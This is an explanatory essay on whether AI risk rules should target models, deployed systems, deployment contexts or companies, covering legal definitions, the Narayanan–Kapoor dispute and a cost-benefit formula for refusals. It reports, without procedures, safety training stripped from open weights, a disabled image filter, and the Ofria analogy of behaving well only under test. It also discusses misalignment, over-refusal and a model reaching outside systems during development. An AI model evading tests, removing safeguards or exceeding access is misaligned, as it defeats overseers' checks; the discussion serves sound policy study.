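# Governing AI risk at the level of the model or of the deployment system

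## What a model, a system and a deployment are

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company policies that aim to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. People often disagree about what these rules should apply to. A rule can apply to a trained AI model, such as the large language model (LLM) inside a chatbot, to the finished product and the setting in which people use it, or to the company behind the product. Those who would start from the product argue that harm comes from whole deployments, since the same LLM can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Others reply that some of a model's dangers are present in every product built on it, and that some exist before there is any product, while only the company that trained the model is using it.

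Both sides of the debate use the terms "model" and "system", but engineers, lawyers and AI companies disagree about where a model ends and a system begins.

### A chatbot in pieces

Suppose a furniture retailer adds a customer-service chatbot to its website and rents the LLM from an AI developer. The LLM is essentially a huge file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusted in small steps during training until the network produced useful text. To be used, the weights need an architecture, which specifies exactly which operations to run on an input, with which weights, and in which order. "Inference" means running an input through the architecture with its weights.

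The retailer then trains an adapter on old chat transcripts so that the LLM's replies sound like its staff. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to the original ones, which stay unchanged; one widely used kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The retailer also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the LLM receives before each customer's message ("discuss only our products, never promise a delivery date"). It connects a database of manuals and return policies, and software adds relevant passages from it to the LLM's input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. One filter blocks abusive messages from customers, and another checks the LLM's replies before they are sent. A refund tool lets the chatbot send small sums back to customers.

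The software has people around it. Some staff take over when the chatbot fails, and a manager has decided how many of them to keep. Some customers are confused, and a few want refunds they are not owed.

### Where the model stops

To distinguish AI models from AI systems, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) began *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* by collecting existing definitions. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word like "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also manually reviewed more than 80 laws, standards and policy documents. In total, they found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model. Many of the model definitions described a model only as part of a system or covered only one special type. The academic search was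 limited to English-language papers and some standards were behind paywalls, so the count mostly describes usage in Europe and the OECD countries.

Their own working definitions cover only neural networks. An AI model is a set of trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these to any other components.

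Sun and colleagues adapted three criteria from a 2024 description by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to decide whether a part belongs to the model. The part should be a core component that the system needs for inference, its parameters should change during training, and they should usually stay fixed after deployment. Sun and colleagues applied these criteria to the parts of an LLM product and then reduced them to two conditions, that the part is a component of the system and that it consists of trained parameters. Architecture fails the second condition because it is not trained. They still include it in the model, since parameters cannot compute anything without it.

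Here is how the retailer's chatbot comes out:

| Part | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Model | Together they perform inference |
| Adapter | Model | Trained parameters that work only with the original weights |
| System prompt | System | Text that the retailer can rewrite at any time |
| Retrieval database | System | Data that software looks up while the chatbot runs |
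| Word-list filter | System | Hand-written rules with no trained parameters |
| Trained filter | System, as a second model | Has its own parameters and makes its own inferences |
| Refund tool | System | Connects the LLM's output to an action |
| Customer's message | None: it is an input | Arrives from outside and changes each time |
| Staff, customers, business purpose | Deployment context | The surroundings in which the system operates |

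A few of these rows are arguable. Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about trained filters. Their summary of the test puts such a filter inside the model "in some cases", but later in the paper they treat output filters as system-level components without qualification. Another of their rules seems to settle the question. Under that rule, several trained parts make up one model when they work together on a single inference and cannot perform it separately. An adapter fits that description, but a filter that labels messages as abusive does not, because it classifies messages on its own and would work just as well in front of a different LLM. Such a filter is easier to think of as a second, smaller model inside the same system. Anyone who has the LLM's weights can run the LLM unchanged without the filter.

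The adapter raises a different problem because it puts the retailer's work inside "the model", which then has two makers. The test also sorts parts by what they are made of, which is a poor guide to how much they matter, because one hostile line in a system prompt may change the chatbot's behaviour more than the adapter does. Sun and colleagues leave open when a modified model becomes a new one. They note that European Commission guidance uses a threshold of a third of the original training compute, but they doubt that compute reflects how significant a modification is. Their example is a 2024 experiment in which Dmitrii Volkov took only minutes to strip the safety training from Llama 3, whose weights Meta had released for download.

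They also leave open whether an agent's tools and the data it retrieves are part of the system. A database that the retailer maintains is fairly easy to count as part of it. If the chatbot searched the open web instead, it would be strange to call the web a component.

There is more agreement that a model alone is not a system. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need additions such as a user interface. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that take actions as well as answer questions, and says an agent will typically count as a system because it has some form of interface. But Lee Sharkey and colleagues argued in 2024 that a bare model can itself be a system with no other parts.

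Most of these schemes have no separate category for the deployment context. The closest term in the Act's definitions, *Article 3*, is "intended purpose", the use the provider intends for a system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The same article distinguishes the provider, who develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses a system under its authority. Our retailer is arguably both, because it assembled the chatbot, put its name on it, and runs it every day.

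### How the words passed into law

The OECD began work on a definition in 2018. It chose to define an "AI system" because, as it explains in *What is AI?*, "AI" alone was too vague to base policy on. Member countries revised the wording in 2023. Under the revised definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

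That definition changed only modestly over the years, but the OECD's idea of a model changed a good deal. In 2019 a model was a representation of the outside world for the system to consult, an idea that Sun and colleagues trace to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. A household robot could use such a model to work out that food is going off behind a closed fridge door, and another part of the robot would decide what to do about it. In 2022 the OECD tried to simplify the definition by merging the model with the logic that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD (2024) memorandum on the revised definition then called a model a core component that makes inferences. This is much closer to how people talk about LLMs, since an LLM writes the reply itself and it is hard to say what it is a model of. The OECD conceded that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist", and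 it deliberately left liability out of its definition.

Legislators have to assign liability, but they still borrowed the OECD's wording. The EU Act's definition of an AI system is close to the OECD's, since each text was drafted with the other in mind, and the Commission cites the OECD memorandum in its *guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out that the Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as an AI model with certain further properties, but never defines an AI model.

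A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53, the state's 2025 bill on the most advanced AI, as it stood at the time. The bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is roughly the OECD's definition of a system, applied to a model. Read literally, it would cover the retailer's whole chatbot.

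AI companies have also used these terms inconsistently in their own documents. A model card is a developer's account of a model's purpose, test results and limits. OpenAI published one for GPT-3 in 2020 and switched to a "system card" with GPT-4 in 2023; Anthropic made the same switch between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues attribute the change to the products, which had grown from bare models into bundles with filters and system prompts. But Google DeepMind still called its Gemini 3 Pro document a "model card" in late 2025, even though it covers product-level safety filtering. The title is therefore a weak guide to what the company tested. A refusal rate measured with filters on applies to the whole bundle and may not hold when someone runs the weights alone.

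### Four places to attach a rule

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the central policy debate as one between regulating models and regulating their uses, and argues for a third option, regulating large developers as companies. Systems are a fourth possible target.

The EU Act has rules for both models and systems. One rule for models presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, however it is later used. As an example of the rules for systems, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act, gives transparency duties for chatbots and other systems that interact with people, where there is a risk of impersonation or deceit. American state legislation provides examples of rules for uses and companies.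 ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) reports state bills on the use of AI in mental health treatment and describes SB 53's requirement that large frontier developers publish a safety framework.

One product can meet several of these conditions at once. The LLM behind the furniture chatbot may exceed the compute threshold, customers must be told that they are chatting with a machine, and the developer may be large enough for California's rules to apply. A rule about hiring would apply to the chatbot only if the retailer used it to screen job applicants.

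### Three questions to keep apart

People who disagree about where a rule belongs are often answering different questions. Some are asking where a risk arises, others where it can be measured, and others who can best reduce it. The answers can differ even between two risks in the same chatbot.

Suppose the chatbot promises a refund that the retailer does not give. The risk comes from combining an LLM that tends to fill gaps with plausible text and a database whose returns page is two years old. Testing the LLM alone would not reveal this risk, because the LLM does not contain the returns policy. The retailer can fix most of the problem in an afternoon by updating the page.

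Suppose a visitor persuades the chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the LLM can do this, the ability is in its weights, and every copy of those weights has it. The developer can test for it before the retailer signs a contract, preferably with the filters off. To reduce the risk, the developer can train the LLM to refuse, whoever hosts it can add filters, and the retailer can add safeguards to its own chat window. The retailer's safeguards do little good if the visitor can use another company's chat window instead.

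Two 2026 papers suggest that testing whole systems matters for both everyday and catastrophic harms. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* warns that people often mistake a passed fairness test on a model for fairness in the whole arrangement of software and people. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which deals with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, Jackson, Raman and colleagues expect most risk modelling to assess the whole system, including its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts. The drawback is that a result obtained on one system may not hold once somebody changes the tools.

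The knowledge and control needed to reduce a risk are often held by different parties. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users know best what they will do with an AI system, but they may be unaware of failures that people further up the supply chain have already found, and no single party sees the whole chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that software suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end-users, which works badly when users are responsible for risks that someone else controls.

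In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data in training. The order applied to the service, but whatever the model had learned from that data was in its weights. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures and user rights, and the company never said publicly whether it had removed or isolated the data. OpenAI controlled both the service and the model, whereas a firm running a chat service on a rented LLM could have switched off the service but could not have retrained the model.

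## The 2024 dispute over whether safety is a property of models

In March 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued against the assumption that someone can determine whether a trained model is safe by examining it, which they considered so common in the AI community that people rarely stated it. Companies were spending heavily on red teaming, in which testers attack a model before release to find its weaknesses. Researchers were trying to make trained refusals harder to get around. Some safety advocates wanted to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Policymakers were looking for a training compute threshold above which a model is risky enough to regulate, and seemed to have settled on 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a choice Narayanan and Kapoor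 thought was rather arbitrary.

They thought this work, though not useless, could never accomplish most of what is needed to make AI safe, because with a few exceptions nobody can answer a question about safety without specifying the setting in which people will use the model.

### The missing context

Whether an email, a news summary or a laboratory protocol does harm usually depends on how someone uses it. A person with bad intentions can leave anything incriminating out of a request. The model then receives a request that an honest person might have sent word for word, so it has no basis for helping one person and refusing the other.

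Phishing is the clearest example. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that LLMs could write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a particular person from public information. But the text of such an email might only mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The harmful part is the file, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

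Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. Even if developers managed to train a model never to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing by hand. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

They make several arguments about bioweapons without separating them. They point out that information on creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts come later: getting raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. These points suggest that a model adds little danger, but they have nothing to do with missing context. Their argument about context is that most of an attacker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general,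 so a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) had already noted in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that criminals and security professionals might both ask for the most effective ways to hack a network, and that an LLM's creator often lacks the context to tell them apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They described a whole phishing attack, in which the attacker scans social media profiles, picks targets, writes the messages and then uses harvested credentials to exploit compromised accounts. They wrote that none of these tasks is inherently malicious, and that the harmful combination exists only in the attacker's own code. This is hard to accept for the last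 task, because there are few legitimate reasons to use other people's stolen credentials.

It also matters how much of the attack one model handles, because an agent that carries out every step has most of the context in its input, while a model that writes a single email lacks it. An attacker can respond by dividing the work among several models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own.

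In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor advised developers against giving a model more context. To judge a user's intentions well, the model might need extensive access to that user's personal information. That would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs, and would create a new store of data for attackers to steal.

### Exceptions and a corrected footnote

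The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, including milder forms such as cheating on homework, where a model cannot detect whether a question is part of an assignment. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the argument also applied, though less strongly, to many cases of bias, accidents and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model processes. They did not work through the details of these cases. They excluded overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from their scope and agreed that studying models makes sense for such harms. For example, one investigation had found that most models often answered questions about the election incorrectly, and a tester can spot a wrong answer without knowing anything about the voter who asked.

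Narayanan and Kapoor allowed some exceptions even within misuse. AI-generated sexual images of children are a problem however they are used, so a model can refuse to generate them without further context. They put the output of memorised copyrighted material in the same category.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally used non-consensual intimate images as their example, but corrected this in a footnote after a Twitter user pointed out the mistake. As in the phishing example, the model lacks the information it needs. It can't tell whether the person pictured agreed, so it can avoid making non-consensual images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor call this blanket refusal a worthwhile tradeoff, which many developers make, whereas refusing to write any email would be hard to justify.

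I think of the footnote as the most important part of the essay for the later dispute.

It shows that missing context does not settle whether a model should refuse. A refusal will also affect honest users, so someone has to compare the harms of refusing and complying.

### The four recommendations

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that defences against misuse sit mainly outside the model, where attackers use its outputs. The best defences against phishing, for example, are email scanners and blacklists of harmful web addresses. Engineers have been improving these for a couple of decades, and they work whether a person or an LLM wrote the message. Such defences would still be needed even if developers fixed jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, because an attacker's request may not break any rule.

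They also wanted people to assess marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. In earlier work with a large group of collaborators, they had found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities but substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The cybersecurity finding describes the models of early 2024. By 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the same two authors wrote that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline always includes the previous model, each release can add little risk while ten releases together add a great deal.

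On this view, open and closed models may not differ much in safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw one potential advantage in closed models. A company that hosts its own model can review the hundreds of queries an account has made and perhaps match them to an attack that has already happened, which is much easier than judging a single message as it arrives.

They argued that red teaming should serve as an early warning. Testers should find out what attackers have newly become able to do, rather than whether someone can misuse a model, because someone always can. For example, testers could build a system that tries to automate a cyberattack from the first search of social media to the theft of data. The model still matters in such a test, since the warning may come when a new model makes an old attack system work.

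Narayanan and Kapoor's last recommendation was that third parties should lead this testing, because developers have a reason to avoid it. If a developer builds a powerful hacking system around its model and finds that it works, it cannot train the problem away, as it could if the model gave out dangerous text, and it must admit to knowingly releasing a model that people can use for attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor praised an OpenAI study of biological threats for comparing LLMs with ordinary internet use, but objected that it did not test whether AI helps anyone get a laboratory, reagents and equipment. They were also wary of third parties, because a small number of effective altruism organisations had funded the groups behind much of the evidence on biological risk.

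### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied on 2 May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe thought Narayanan and Kapoor had made several important points and some incorrect ones. The reply's conclusion, which O'Keefe called boring, was that some interventions belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the deployment context. O'Keefe argued that choosing the best level takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

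The two titles contradict each other less than they seem to. O'Keefe calls safety a model property in the sense that changing the model is sometimes a good way to improve safety. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask whether anyone can judge safety by looking at the model alone. Changing a model can improve safety even if nobody can, just as better brakes make car journeys safer even though nobody can tell from the brakes whether a journey will be safe.

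Some disagreement remains about emphasis. Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences against misuse must *primarily* be outside the model, and "sometimes" is compatible with that. Getting further requires a way to decide which risks call for which kind of intervention.

Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, but its stated aim is to offer a method for structuring the debate, not to settle it. It presents a case for working on models as well, because changes at training and release can reduce risks in many later uses and some outputs may be harmful in themselves. Its main complaint is that companies reduce hazards (possible future harms) one component at a time, without checking whether the combined effort reduces the harm people actually suffer.

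The essay compares this to New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Treating the broken levee as the hazard led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. In a more direct example, developers train chatbots not to produce certain content, but very long conversations can wear down that training, and users have reported harm to their mental health. The essay recommends starting from the harm and mapping the technical and organisational parts that contribute to it. Deployers would assess the risks of their own uses, and outside experts would help decide where to intervene.

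This approach suits harms that people have already experienced. It's harder to apply to a harm that has never happened, such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help, because the map would depend on the same speculation about capabilities that the essay criticises.

Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, goes further towards the deployment side and calls for "safe ecosystems" rather than just safe models. Terren cites a hiring tool that ranked applicants lower if they had attended women's colleges, and blames past hiring decisions and a lack of oversight rather than a technical failure. But if the tool learned the bias from past decisions, the bias was in its trained parameters, and a test of the model could have found it. The employer's oversight determined whether anyone looked for the bias and whether rejected applicants had any recourse.

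### An example with numbers

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests for help with emails, of which 1,000 are for phishing and read exactly like the rest. (The figures here and in the examples below are invented.) If the developer trains the model to refuse half of all the requests, it will refuse both kinds at the same rate, stopping 500 phishing emails and blocking 499,500 honest ones.

Now suppose the model writes all the emails, and a mail filter checks them on arrival. The filter can see where each link leads. It catches 99% of phishing emails and wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest ones, so it stops 990 phishing emails and blocks 999 honest ones.

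In its strongest form, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that the filter does better than the refusing model only because it has information that the model lacks. For each phishing email stopped, the model blocks 999 honest emails and the filter blocks about one. Making the model refuse more or less often does not help, because it always blocks honest and harmful requests in the same proportion as it receives them.

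It does not follow that refusing everyone is always wrong. Take a group of requests that a model cannot tell apart, and let *p* be the share that are harmful. Let *H* be the average harm that follows from a harmful request, and *m* the share of that harm that would not happen anyway, say because the person would otherwise have used a search engine. Let *B* be the average benefit of answering an honest request. Refusing a request then prevents an expected harm of *p* × *m* × *H* and gives up an expected benefit of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Blanket refusal pays when

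*p* × *m* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Anderljung and Hazell's "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" leads to the same condition. They multiply two ratios: the total harm of misuse to the total value of legitimate use, and an intervention's effect on misuse to its effect on legitimate use. (Their prose inverts the second ratio, but their equation is correct.) Blanket refusal blocks every harmful and every legitimate request, so the second ratio is one. The product is then (*p* × *m* × *H*) / ((1 − *p*) × *B*), and refusal is worthwhile when this exceeds one.

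Here is the condition applied to three groups of requests:

| Group of requests | *p* | *m* | *H* | *B* | Harm prevented per refusal | Benefit lost per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emails | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | $50 | $1 | $0.005 | about $1 |
| General bioengineering | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | $1 billion | $20 | $0.10 | about $20 |
| Help making a dangerous pathogen spread more easily | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $1 billion | $200 | $1,000 | about $200 |

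The $1 billion is the expected damage from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion attack. Refusal does more good than harm only in the bottom row, even though 9,999 out of 10,000 people in that group are honest and the model would add only 1% to the danger.

Rare attackers weaken the case for refusal, since a smaller *p* means more honest users turned away for each attacker. But a large enough harm can outweigh this. With these figures, refusing to help with emails would be worthwhile only if the average phishing email did about $10,000 of damage, which is implausible because most people ignore them. For the pathogen requests, the break-even point is about $200 million per harmful request. A pandemic could do so much damage that even a small chance of one carries an expected harm above that figure.

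The condition also shows what is wrong with the claim that a safe model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A developer can have the model answer general biology questions and refuse a narrow set where harmful requests are more common and the answers are harder to find elsewhere. An attacker could still get some help from the general answers, so the model would not be perfectly safe, but it is unreasonable to expect perfect safety from one defence among several.

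Narayanan and Kapoor's better point, about *m* and *H*, is that a chatbot's answer makes little difference to an attacker's chances if laboratory work is the real obstacle. If the chance of a successful attack were 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the harm prevented in the bottom row would fall to $100 and no longer exceed the cost of refusing. Nobody knows such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so the formula is more useful for identifying what the two sides need to argue about than for settling the dispute.

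Downstream defences also change the result. If a mail filter stops 99% of phishing emails, the average harm of writing one falls from $50 to 50 cents, and the case for refusal weakens further. No comparable filter stops a pathogen once it is spreading. Anderljung and Hazell similarly concluded, without the arithmetic, that restrictions on capabilities make sense when later interventions are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

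### Finding out who is asking

A company can also assess risk better by learning more about its users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) uses the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Whether the question is potentially harmful depends on who asks it, and a safety system that judges only by the wording is easy to fool. The paper proposes checking users instead, for example through their institutional affiliation.

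In the pathogen example, suppose there are 100,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. The company verifies the users behind 90,000 requests, only one of which is harmful. Refusing a verified user's request prevents about $111 of expected harm but gives up a $200 benefit, so the company should answer. Nine of the other 10,000 requests are harmful, so refusing one of these prevents about $9,000 of expected harm. The model's weights are the same for both groups. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that context matters, but it also shows that a provider can sometimes obtain the context before the model answers, instead of leaving the problem to defences further downstream.

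The effect of a refusal also depends on what other companies' models will provide. In a 2026 post, *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher describes asking for help designing a vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would provide, while DeepSeek gave substantially more help, and the researcher used DeepSeek to design the vaccine's components. This is one person's account, but it shows how *m* falls when another model will answer, because an attacker could have switched too. The benefit lost also falls, because the honest researcher still got help. The refusals then prevent little harm and block little benefit, but they send people to the provider with the fewest safeguards.

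### Dangerous capability travels with the model

The calculation doesn't require the model itself to refuse. A company that hosts an LLM can put a filter in front of it and get much the same result. The two approaches differ when somebody else gets the weights, because the company's filters, user checks and activity logs don't come with them. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model, could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

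One form of the objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that context may determine whether a particular answer does harm, but the ability to give that answer is in the model's weights, as in the nerve agent example. If the developer doesn't remove that ability, everyone downstream has to deal with it, including people who don't know it is there.

Training a model to refuse is only a partial answer, since people can remove refusals from open weights, as Volkov did with Llama 3. Developers can also try to prevent the model from learning dangerous capabilities, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering dual-use biology out of the training data lowered biothreat knowledge without hurting general capabilities. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat such capability control as a separate goal from alignment. They say alignment often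 depends on context and people's preferences, whereas capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone actively tries to get around them. They would apply capability control to the training data, the weights and the system around the model, so even these hard limits would not rely on the model alone.

Some outputs can also be recognised as dangerous with very little context. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 experiment in which two researchers altered a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed over 40,000 toxins within hours, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical warfare agents. A filter can act on predicted toxicity without knowing who asked, and an approval process could let legitimate researchers through. But Anderljung and Hazell thought that measures outside AI, such as screening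 orders at companies that synthesise chemicals, were likely even more important, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They argue that restricting access to dangerous models gains little time. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and by their estimate open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would need to license new models and restrict open weights, and they would have to do more as models improved. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient to attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology,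 paying people who report software flaws, and helping schools and hospitals test their own defences.

They concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience so far, and that resilience needs cooperation between many more institutions than a restriction on a few companies does. This weakens their case somewhat, because the argument for leaving a risk to downstream defences depends on those defences existing when the capability arrives. A delay of a few months also matters more if people use it to build the defences.

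### Misalignment

The other form of the objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about misuse, whereas many people worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or uses methods its developers did not intend. The missing-context argument is that a phisher succeeds because the model has no information about the phisher's plans. This does not apply to misalignment, where there may be no malicious user and the question is how the model itself tends to behave.

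Korzekwa (2023) raised this concern a year before the essay, in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. Rules for products usually assume that harm comes after release, so a company can build and test a product before deciding whether to sell it. Korzekwa argued that an advanced AI could do serious harm while its developer was still building or testing it, for example by getting into outside computer systems, and that a rule that applied only from deployment would therefore come too late.

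Korzekwa also doubted that tests of a finished model would reveal the problem. In one experiment, the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Ofria paused the simulation at each mutation, measured the mutant's reproduction in a separate test environment and removed any that had sped up. Reproduction rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop reproducing there. These programs were far simpler than an LLM, but the experiment shows that selection can produce good behaviour in tests without producing it elsewhere. Tests of a whole system in an artificial setting could fail in the same way, so the difficulty applies to both sides.

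In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor extended their position to misalignment. They called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, and argued that the main defences are again downstream, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure. They also expected organisations to catch bad behaviour early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with anything important.

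The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that this works only while AI systems remain fairly weak. It agrees that control measures are valuable early on and might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable. But it argues that comparisons with ordinary phishing protection fail when the adversary is more capable than the defenders. It offers espionage as a closer comparison, since an agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its own employees are spies. It also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a non-speculative risk, yet forecasters disagree widely about its probability too. The paper adds that in early March 2020 some people still thought the worst scenarios for COVID-19 unlikely because those scenarios rested on unproven assumptions.

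Much of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become, and choosing to govern models or systems can't settle that. The two sides are closer on measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor list the ability to examine a system's internals as one of the defender's advantages in detecting deception, and for an LLM that largely means studying the model. But examining the model once before release may not be enough. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) warns that misalignment could also spread while a model is in use.

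## Driverless cars and permits tied to roads

Safety engineers would largely agree that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing the setting. Their discipline emerged around 1950 in response to spaceflight and new military technology, and they assess a product in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the best safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

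Driverless cars show how a government can regulate AI at the level of the deployment system. California permits a company to run a driverless service on certain roads and can withdraw part of that permission if something goes wrong, as it did in November 2026.

### Safety as a property of the whole

This practice rests on the theory that safety comes from how equipment, people and organisations interact. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is its best-known proponent, and Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied it to AI. On this view, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, and making one part more reliable may not make the whole system safer.

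*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) draws on both writers and uses the example of ships taking on liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, and operators in a control room decide what to do. If the predictions are nearly always right, poorly trained operators may stop paying attention and miss the rare error. A test of the prediction model alone would not reveal this. Flehmig and colleagues propose multiplying the usual risk estimate by a number between 0 and 2, which is below 1 when the AI, the operators and the organisation work well together. They leave open how to calculate this number, so for now it serves mainly as a reminder to consider these factors.

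In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Dobbe used the same theory to criticise policy on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. Software becomes unsafe when it is so complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, a problem known as the curse of flexibility. Companies make this worse by not letting people who build products on their models look inside them. Dobbe expected certification of frontier models to fail and to help companies keep their products secret. As a cautionary example, the essay describes how nine people died after the chief executive of Peanut Corporation of America had staff retest contaminated peanuts until a test came back negative.

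The peanut case is a better argument against letting companies control their own tests than against testing. Dobbe's main argument also partly supports rules for models. If products are unsafe partly because their builders can't examine the model inside, one remedy is to require the developer to let them examine it. Dobbe's claim that the inherent risks have nothing to do with capabilities is hard to accept for the nerve agent example, where the danger is that the LLM can help.

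### Where a car may drive

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a vehicle should drive safely, such as road layout, speed limits and weather. It limits the conditions in which engineers have to look for hazards.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) uses driverless cars to distinguish doing a task from doing it safely. A car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could make every turn correctly and still break the safety requirement. Khlaaf argues that AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat alignment, getting a system to do what people intend, as if it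 were safety.

In California, a company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before its cars can drive themselves on public roads. A testing permit lets a company try out the technology, while a deployment permit lets it run a commercial service. The California DMV (2021) explained this difference when it issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs authorisation from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

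The permission covers only specified areas. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, could at first operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and mostly within the city limits of Los Angeles. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the DMV enlarged this territory on 21 November 2025. The permission also depends on the vehicle. According to a Waymo filing with the commission, the DMV had approved a new vehicle platform for use in the company's operational design domains.

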